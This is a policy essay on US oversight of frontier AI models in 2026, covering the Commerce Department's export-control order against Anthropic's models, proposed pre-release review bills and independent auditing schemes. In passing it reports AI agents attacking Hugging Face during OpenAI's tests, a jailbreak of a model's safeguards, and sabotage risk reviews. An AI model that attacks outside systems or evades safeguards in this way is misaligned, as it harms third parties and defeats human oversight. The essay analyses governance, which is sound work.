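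Both grounds also depend on whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as outside export control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on BIS's website. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought Commerce did not yet have this power.

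Commerce's best reply may be that a rival with access to a model can copy its abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing source code from compiled software, which engineers can sometimes do. Export rules still do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the possibility of copying a model may not be enough to make access to it an export either.

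Rozenshtein also suggests that Commerce could justify controls on dangerous answers, because export rules cover information that people need to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include instructions for a cyber weapon. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, which was the factual question in dispute. A control on the weights alone would be the easiest to defend, but it would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

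Overall, Commerce probably had some authority over these models, but its case for banning all foreign access looks weak.

### The exemption from the APA

Export law can make even a weak decision hard to challenge, because it exempts Commerce's export-control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Under section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, those functions "shall not be subject to" sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5. An online copy of the section, U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, had the same wording in March 2026.

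Commerce therefore does not have to follow the APA's notice-and-comment process before making an export rule, or its hearing procedures before deciding a case. The APA's standards for judicial review do not apply either, including the one the Supreme Court applied in the airbag case. Vermont Yankee stopped judges from adding to the APA's minimum procedures, and Congress exempted export controls from most of those procedures.

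The exemption does not cancel procedures that the export statute itself requires, such as the notice and comment period for identifying emerging technology. A court could also still consider whether Commerce exceeded its powers. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada argued in a lawsuit filed on 23 June that it had.

Congress kept the full APA hearing for civil penalties, so Commerce must hold one before it fines an exporter $300,000, but it could remove a product from hundreds of millions of users without a formal hearing. When Congress passed the statute in 2018, it was probably thinking of letters about shipments of goods, where a wrong decision delays a sale.

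The export statute's exemptions do not include the Freedom of Information Act (section 552), but a separate provision requires Commerce to withhold information about licences and investigations unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Lutnick, as Secretary, could therefore have published at least some of his reasons.

### Comparison with ordinary procedure

De Mooy (2026) accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She asks whether a developer could find out what triggers a review, how long it can last, who gets early access, how to contest a decision and what the public will learn. The table applies similar standards to the two cases.

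| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Notice | Disputed; the order took effect at once | OpenAI held talks with officials before the launch |
| Reasons | Legal grounds and a general security concern | The government published none |
| Time limit | None; in force until Commerce replaced the letter | None published; lasted about 12 days |
| Way to contest it | Apply for a licence from the department that issued the order | No formal decision to contest |
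| Public reporting | Anthropic's statement and leaked letters | OpenAI's announcement |

The lack of published criteria probably did the most damage. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. The government therefore had a chance to examine the safeguards before 9 June, but it had no public standard for how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough. Anthropic had said openly that perfect resistance is impossible and that some jailbreaks would succeed. A standard that allowed for this would have given both sides a way to assess the new jailbreak.

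Officials could publish a standard without revealing their tests. De Mooy points out that encryption export rules long stated a key length above which controls applied, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A model's hacking ability is much harder to express as one number, but officials could at least name the abilities that trigger a review and the kind of evidence they need.

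Her proposal for time limits would also have changed the GPT-5.6 case. A review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. In the actual review, OpenAI could not tell its customers how long they would wait, and the government did not have to justify prolonging it.

Outsiders also know little about how the government chose who received early access. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had approval in early August, with no published conditions for getting it. A security company on the list could use the new model to find flaws in its clients' systems weeks before its competitors could.

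Public information may have become scarcer over the summer. De Mooy cites a report that, days after the June order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments.

### The government's defence

The case for acting quickly was strong on 12 June. Fable 5 was already public, and if the jailbreak worked as Sacks claimed, every day of notice would have given attackers another day to use it. The deadline for the framework was seven weeks away, so officials had no finished procedure to follow. They said they had asked Anthropic to act voluntarily and turned to export controls only after it refused. Even Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal theory, accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern.

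Secrecy also had a purpose, because a detailed public explanation might have shown attackers how to repeat the jailbreak or revealed what US intelligence agencies knew about foreign hackers.

At the July hearing, Kessler defended the process. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but he told the committee that "is informed" letters do not require their formal approval, and this one had not gone through an interagency review. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he denied that Commerce had acted because of a phone call. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He also rejected the idea that more regulation means more national security.

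Kessler's account fits the military-intelligence regulation, which lets BIS notify a company directly. It fits the emerging-technology statute less well, because that law requires several departments to help identify the technology. Consulting another department might have been useful even where the law doesn't require it. Before Commerce shut down a rival product, that department's officials could have asked whether GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic claimed.

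Urgency also becomes a weaker excuse as the days pass. In Eldridge's case, the Supreme Court accepted a hearing held after the government had stopped his payments. Commerce could have shut off the models on Friday and given Anthropic a written account of the jailbreak the following week, followed by a hearing before an official who had no part in the decision. It could have kept the technical details confidential and published a summary. The models would have stayed offline while officials investigated.

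### How much does one episode prove?

The summer's events show that officials with wide discretion can act within hours and also change course quickly. Both restrictions ended sooner than a full 30-day review under the executive order would have. A formal process might have kept Fable 5 offline longer, particularly if each side had needed time to prepare its case.

They also show how hard it is to tell a sound decision from an arbitrary one when officials give few reasons. Anthropic was already in court over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. These facts made the order look like a punishment. Two weeks later, however, the government also held back OpenAI's model, which suggests that the concern about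 hacking was genuine. Both motives may have played a part. If the jailbreak was dangerous, the government hurt its own case by staying silent, because Congress, allies and customers had no way to see that it was right.

The episode is much weaker evidence about regulators in general. BIS was using an export law to control a service that most people used without exporting anything. Congress had exempted the agency from rules that most federal agencies must follow, and no statute set criteria for judging an AI model. An agency with published thresholds, a deadline and a duty to explain refusals might still be slow, badly informed or too close to the companies, but this summer's events provide no evidence on that. They do weaken the assumption that developers are free to release what they like if there is no licensing law. Several members of Congress have proposed a statute to replace the present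 system, which can already stop a release.

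## Should a regulator review or approve models before release?

A government that reviews AI models before release can have four powers: to see a model, to test it, to delay its release and to forbid its release. The executive order of 2 June covered only seeing and testing, and only if the developer agreed. Each stronger power needs more justification. To see a model, officials need secure access and staff who understand what they find. To forbid its release, they also need a standard that the model has failed to meet.

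Weaker regulatory powers can be useful on their own. An agency that could delay a release by 30 days, but not forbid it, would have time to warn hospitals and software companies about flaws the model can find. If an agency could forbid a release but not test the model, it would have to rely on the developer's own results or on complaints from competitors.

### How drug and reactor approval work

Under pre-release approval, a developer may not release a model until a government body consents or its deadline to object passes. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. He is wrong about cars, because American carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards, and the government tests some cars afterwards and can order recalls. Drugs and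 reactors are better examples of pre-release approval.

The FDA has all four powers over new drugs but uses them at different stages. Before a company tests a drug on people, it sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The company may start the trial after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The company runs the trials itself, often after agreeing with the FDA on what they should measure, and the FDA then checks the data. The FDA aims to decide on most new compounds within about a year, or eight months for urgent ones, and the company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The statute lists the grounds for refusal. A company whose drug is refused can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

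The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its main approval before construction. Its staff examine the design and run some of the calculations themselves, a committee of outside experts advises it, and opponents can ask for a hearing. Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 to build and run two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, and received its licences in February 2012.

Drug approval and reactor licensing both depend on some agreement about what to measure. A trial of a blood-pressure drug measures blood pressure and side effects. For reactors, the NRC uses a benchmark of about one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. Frontier models have few agreed measures, and even METR's time horizons depend heavily on how testers score cheating. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve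 themselves, two of the main dangers a federal reviewer would look for.

For approval to work, the product also has to stay much the same afterward. A patient takes the same compound that the company tested, and a reactor licence lasts 40 years. But a developer can retrain an AI model in days, and a customer can connect it to new tools in an afternoon.

Harm is easiest to measure for drugs, because thousands of patients take them and doctors report what goes wrong. Reactor accidents are too rare to give a reliable rate, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates their likelihood from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. This makes nuclear power the closer comparison for AI, but engineers have decades of records on pumps, and nobody has a similar record of how often a model's safeguards fail against determined attackers or how often such a failure leads to a disaster.

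These differences are a serious but not decisive problem for approval, because the FDA did not begin with modern endpoints either. Congress gave it power over new drugs in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent had killed about 100 people. At first, companies had to show only that a drug was safe. Congress added proof of effectiveness in 1962, and the FDA's demands did much to shape the modern clinical trial. An AI regulator could also push developers towards better tests, but until those existed, it would be approving or refusing models on weak evidence.

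### What the proposals would do

The most detailed text is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It does not require anyone to approve a model. Developers would publish a report on each model by the time they deployed it, and the largest developers would hire licensed assessors. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Sexton objects that nobody has to decide whether to block a model before the public gets it.

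The American AI Security Act would require review before release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the NSA their models, safety tests and deployment plans before a first release or after a substantial modification. The NSA would check whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In most cases the developer could release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

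OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals within eight days in June, and Khan's analysis shows that they differ widely. OpenAI proposed a mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, but CAISI could not block a release, so a model could fail every test and still launch on time. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

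Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, wants binding federal standards and government examiners who check developers continuously. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* also proposes letting officials order a halt to a model in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | OpenAI | Third Way | ARI |
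|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations | "Covered" models, new or substantially modified | Frontier models; threshold undefined | Training volume and capability | 10^26 operations and $100 million a year spent on training |
| Reviewer | Commerce Secretary, in emergencies | NSA | CAISI | CAISI or licensed private bodies | A federal regulator |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | 30 days, plus 30 | A deadline for CAISI | Limited, but length left open | 72 hours, unless officials go to court |
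| If officials do nothing | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Left open | Release goes ahead |
| Grounds for stopping a release | Imminent catastrophic risk | Developer has not followed NSA recommendations | None | Model could cause catastrophic harm | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce, then a court | None reported | Not needed | Left open | A court must approve any extension |

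ARI's plan contains a stricter rule, separate from its emergency power. Developers would have to write the conditions for stopping into their own frameworks, and if someone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, deployment would halt until the dispute was settled. In the invented case of two conflicting biology tests, the model would have to wait. This rule protects the public well, but anyone with standing to raise a dispute could delay a launch, so the plan would need to specify who has standing.

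Older bills went further than most of these. S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with an Energy Department evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. In 2024 the U.S. Congress received a proposal for an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. By contrast, a June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would rely on voluntary agreements between developers and government testers.

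None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That helps supporters of mandatory rules, but President Trump can veto a bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need some Republican votes. A few Republicans might join them, since seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, still considers the scope and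 timing of any law uncertain.

The FRONTIER Act is also likely to change. The July version would stop states from adding obligations in several areas, but an outline Trahan published on 19 November would let them keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported that no new bill text had followed. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, was drafting his own testing bill. He also wanted Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the session ended. That act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident, but only for systems that companies offer to others, so it would not have covered the unreleased model involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

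### Thirty days, or sixty

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many capability tests into one index. Models that reach the top of the index have stayed there for a median of about 49 days. A 30-day review would take more than half that time, and a 60-day review would take longer.

The delay is shorter if the review overlaps with the developer's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after SecureBio first got access to it. If the NSA had started on the same day as SecureBio and taken 30 days, the launch would have been delayed by only eight days, to 25 November. With the extension, it would have been delayed to 25 December. But OpenAI replaced a faulty variant during those weeks. If the replacement had counted as a new model and restarted the review period, the launch would have been delayed past 25 November even without the extension. A developer would then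 have a reason not to fix a fault until the review was over.

A developer can keep its lead despite a review delay if its competitors wait just as long. Suppose company A finishes a model on day 0 and company B finishes a better one on day 49. If both wait 60 days, A launches on day 60 and B on day 109, so A still leads for 49 days. If officials take 60 days to review A's model but only 30 to review B's, B launches on day 79 and A leads for 19 days. If B is a foreign company that no US agency reviews, it launches on day 49 and A never leads. Between American competitors, then, unequal treatment affects the lead more than the length of the review does, though users wait longer either way.

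### What should silence mean?

The 1938 drug law had a default much like Gottheimer's. A company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA stepped in. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the safety data were poor and repeatedly told the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress abolished the default in 1962, and drugs have needed the FDA's express approval since.

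Kelsey prevented many injuries by using a loophole. A strict 60-day limit would probably have put thalidomide on the American market. But an official who disliked a company could use the same loophole to keep its product off the market for years. A law that sets a time limit therefore has to state what a complete application contains and how often the reviewer may send it back.

Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA had approved just before its deadlines were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, but the finding is plausible because a reviewer with two days left has little time to follow up a strange result.

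If developers may release a model whenever the regulator misses its deadline, an understaffed agency will approve models by default. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's plan, in which the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The same shortage becomes a ban if a missed deadline counts as a refusal. The federal government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, longer than a full 30-day review. A compromise would let the developer release the model to vetted customers after the deadline, while the public waited for a decision. Sexton wants companies to release models in tiers anyway, starting with the people who defend critical infrastructure.

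### Harm that cannot be undone

The main argument for approval is that remedies after release may come too late. A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, or take back instructions for a biological weapon that the model has already given someone. If a release started an epidemic, the public would gain little from a fine or lawsuit afterwards.

Opponents can reply that most frontier models run on their developers' servers. Monitoring and a quick shutdown can limit many kinds of harm from these models, including most misuse that takes weeks of repeated queries. Anthropic, for example, disabled two models worldwide within hours of the June order. The argument for approval is therefore much stronger for downloadable models, and for the first model of any kind to reach a dangerous new level of biological ability, than for a later update to a hosted model. A legislature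 could require approval in those first two cases and a simple notice for other releases.

Approval before release also does not address dangers that arise inside a company before then, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents during OpenAI's tests. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan cover internal use, and covering it seems more important after this year than it did in 2025.

Supporters also have an argument from competition, because a rule that applies to every developer removes Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least within one country. Gottheimer said in June that responsible companies had cooperated with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but that the country couldn't trust this to remain the norm.

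The objection to official approval is that it can make companies less careful. A developer that knows the NSA will examine its model may do less checking itself, and after an accident it can point out that the government cleared the release. ARI answers that passing an examination should never protect a developer from liability. This seems right, though juries may still be lenient towards a company that passed.

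### Staff, politics and competition

CAISI has a budget of about $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic reviews. Congress has not even authorised it in statute, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A rough calculation gives an idea of the need. Suppose five developers each release six covered models a year. The average number under review at any time is the number arriving per year multiplied by the length of each review in years:

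30 × (30 ÷ 365) ≈ 2.5 with 30-day reviews, and 30 × (60 ÷ 365) ≈ 4.9 with 60-day reviews.

If each review occupies 15 specialists, the agency needs between 37 and 74 of them. At $400,000 each for pay and computing, they would cost about $15 million to $30 million a year. These figures are illustrative, but funding the specialists would probably be easier than finding 74 people who could earn far more at a developer. The draft bill that FedScoop described would have given CAISI $100 million a year, and fees from developers could add more, as drug companies' fees do for the FDA.

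The choice of agency also matters. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA full access to models. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but its expertise in virology is less obvious, and it would need help from other parts of government. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews.

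The objection about political misuse became more persuasive in June, when the government cut off Fable 5 without publishing its evidence. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI the same way after a similar report. He accepts that any administration could use a legal power over releases for reasons other than safety, but argues that the White House already has such power in practice, so a statute would limit it.

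A statute's wording determines whether it limits the government's power to restrict models. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons for a final order and make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce justified the June order partly by the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. A future Commerce Secretary could cite the same risk and argue that the Act's emergency procedure did not apply.

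The bill also gives the Secretary more discretion than its language about emergencies suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, the disaster need not be close, so a model that carries a material risk today would qualify. That could include several models already on sale.

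Approval can also protect established companies. Khan compares audits and mandatory evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier. OpenAI can employ a year-round compliance team, while a new competitor might have to delay its only product. The usual answer is to exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed assessments only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, but its emergency power applies to every frontier developer. This division is sensible because a small company can build a dangerous model.

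The bill's compute threshold is less sensible because officials can raise it from 10^26 operations but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall outside the law. ARI would let the regulator adjust the threshold and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

Foreign competition is the hardest of these objections to answer, because an American agency can't delay a model that a Chinese company publishes for anyone to download. Gottheimer's companion bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices only. Supporters can reply that a developer can still use a delayed model in its own research, so the country loses sales and early use more than scientific progress, and that a careless release would give foreign attackers the same tool. These replies could justify a wait of one or two months, but not a system that took a year.

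### The sceptics' best case

Libertarian and free-market think tanks have argued against this kind of approval since long before frontier AI. The Cato Institute has criticised the FDA's power over drugs for decades. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, defends what he calls permissionless innovation, the idea that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show they will cause serious harm.

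Their best evidence comes from the FDA. Officials there have a strong incentive to wait, because one who approves a dangerous drug faces hearings and bad press, while nobody can name the patients who died because a good drug arrived two years late. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs per year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun earlier and also occurred abroad, and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked, but few economists think the delay did no harm.

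Sceptics can add that AI's benefits and dangers often come from the same ability. A model that finds software flaws helps the engineers who repair them. If a review keeps it from a small hospital's contractor for two months, criminals may find the flaws in the hospital's software first, using an older or foreign model. Since nobody agrees on the tests, officials would also have to decide largely by instinct. Sceptics would rather make companies report incidents, punish those that cause harm, and leave the rest to customers and courts.

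This is a strong case against requiring approval for every release. It is weaker for biological weapons, where defenders can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update, and where a developer might not have enough money to pay for the damage. It is not a case against letting officials see and test a model while the company finishes its own preparations. If those preparations take 22 days anyway, a mandatory review during that time adds little burden and may find a problem.

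### Who should write the regulator's own procedure?

Congress could write the review procedure into a statute or direct an agency to set it by rule. The choice matters to developers because, under *Vermont Yankee*, a court generally can't add a hearing or a deadline that Congress left out.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wrote its emergency procedure in detail and left the rest, including minimum standards for safety frameworks, for the agency to write through notice and comment. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.

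The draft is careful but leaves two gaps. First, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, a developer could lose 45 of the 49 days that a leading model typically spends at the top, and no judge would have examined the evidence. ARI's 72-hour rule would involve a court much sooner. Second, the draft requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published relevant testing methods. The Secretary could avoid the assessment by publishing none, which gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods that Congress should want published.

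Agencies can be slow to make rules. The bill would give officials 180 days to write the standards, but Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had not settled which incidents the law covers. She also points out that OpenAI's blueprint leaves out the Administrative Procedure Act, whose requirements help keep developers from privately shaping the rules that bind them.

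Congress should put the deadlines, the effect of agency silence, the grounds for refusal and the right to appeal in the statute, because these limit the agency and it shouldn't be free to loosen them. The tests will need revision every few months, which Congress can't do. An agency could publish a short list of tests by rule and update the details in guidance, provided it never applied a new version to a model already under review. ARI also proposes that the whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renews it, which would force lawmakers to revisit whatever they got wrong. A first review after two or three years would be more useful, because nine years is a long time in this field.

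## Can independent auditors set or check the procedure?

An agency that can't hire enough specialists could leave some of the work to private auditors. Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028, California has passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, and Anthropic has given outside researchers desks in its offices. The White House Accord commits its signatories to hiring auditors. Under these plans, an "auditor" might check whether a developer followed its framework, test the model, or write the standard the developer has to meet.

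To check compliance, an auditor mostly needs people to question and documents, including the full framework, the test logs and the record of the decision. For example, when METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. An auditor can check compliance months after a release, and some of the work resembles ordinary accountancy.

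A tester needs access to the model before release, with enough time and computing power to probe it. Access to versions without the outer filters also helps, as SecureBio's experience with GPT-6.2 Astra showed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

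Writing a standard requires knowing how several developers test their models, but not access to any particular unreleased model. The standard needs legal force to bind a developer that disagrees with it.

In the hypothetical case of the two biology tests, a compliance auditor would find that the company had broken no rule, because its framework has none for conflicting results. A tester would add a third score. Only a standard that specifies which score counts would resolve the conflict before the 20th.

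### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), it is the first US law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reported that advocates had wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law included it.

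The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes the audit mainly a compliance check. A developer must publish a framework and follow it, and the auditor reports whether the developer substantially did so, where it deviated and how well its internal controls work. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including the full text of documents published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can forbid notes or copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

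State officials may see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them a redacted copy of the report, and if they ask for the full report, the developer may still withhold trade secrets and security details. The developer must keep the unredacted version, so the Attorney General could try to obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to sue.

The auditor cannot stop a release and will usually review it afterward. An annual audit would cover four or five models at the pace of OpenAI's autumn releases. It is better suited to finding recurring problems, such as a safety committee that never sees the raw results, than to preventing one bad launch. The law also doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is any good, so a company with vague thresholds could pass every year.

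The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accounting has such standards, but few exist for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have to decide much of what the phrase means. The audit requirement takes effect later, giving them about a year and a half from the signing to build the expertise. According to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, lawmakers agreed to that date in amendments that also clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, partly to address concerns from Anthropic.

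### California's rules for a voluntary market

Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show that it has the expertise to assess AI risks and that the companies it assesses do not control it. It may charge those companies market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must report to the state each year on its methods and funding, but it doesn't have to report its findings.

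A developer's main incentive to use such a body is legal. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have made a company immune from civil claims over a model that a private body had certified. By June 2026, according to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would instead have created a state commission to write the standards for auditors. The final act includes neither the immunity nor the commission, and Senator McNerney's office presents it as a voluntary and flexible framework. The agency must still consult working groups on standards, and these groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

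The companion law sets rules for the auditors. From 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who worked at the company within the past year and had responsibility there for the subject of the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version lets them start negotiating for one once their part in the audit is over.

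The auditor must list any gaps in the evidence or access it had, which would make it harder to present a superficial check as a thorough one. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. SB 53 doesn't require audits either, so California has organised a profession of auditors but does not yet require any frontier audits. The Legislature could build on the registry if it adopts the November proposal for licensed auditors, but not before 2029 unless it changes the date.

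### Evaluators inside the company

Private agreements have moved faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in an essay of 12 September, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

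Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories the two sides defined beforehand, and METR may tell the public whether it thought a redaction was justified. Evaluators on Anthropic's middle tier may also publish without permission but have less access than METR. Those on the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Anthropic was also working with the consultancy Accenture and had begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* mentions OpenAI's promise of a similar scheme but gives no terms.

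| | What the auditor may see | What the public gets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Everything reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted report, from the developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Whatever the company agrees to show | No assessment results required | Usually the company |
| California AB 1405 | Whatever the company agrees to show | No report required | Usually the company |
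| METR at Anthropic | Nearly what employees see | METR's own findings, with narrow redactions | METR's donors |

None of these arrangements lets the auditor stop a release.

Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom US regulators station inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can tell Anthropic and then the public if it finds something alarming. The size of the team is also a problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people could still examine one release decision closely, which may be a better use of their time than trying to read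 everything.

METR has shown that it will criticise a company it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too badly framed to reveal much about risk. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. On 20 October, METR published another review, of a section of Anthropic's August risk report.

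Another METR report, on 5 November, supports the point about speed. After studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. In the spring review of four companies, by contrast, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted, except where it noted otherwise.

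In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. That danger is real, but an auditor who reported to a regulator could have handed over the evidence without publishing it. McCandlish also pointed out that this study was separate from the embedded team, which works under the narrower redaction rules. Outsiders can't yet tell how narrow those rules will be in practice when a finding is both important and commercially awkward.

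### Who pays the auditor?

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a randomised trial at factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Gujarat already required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the contract.

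The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

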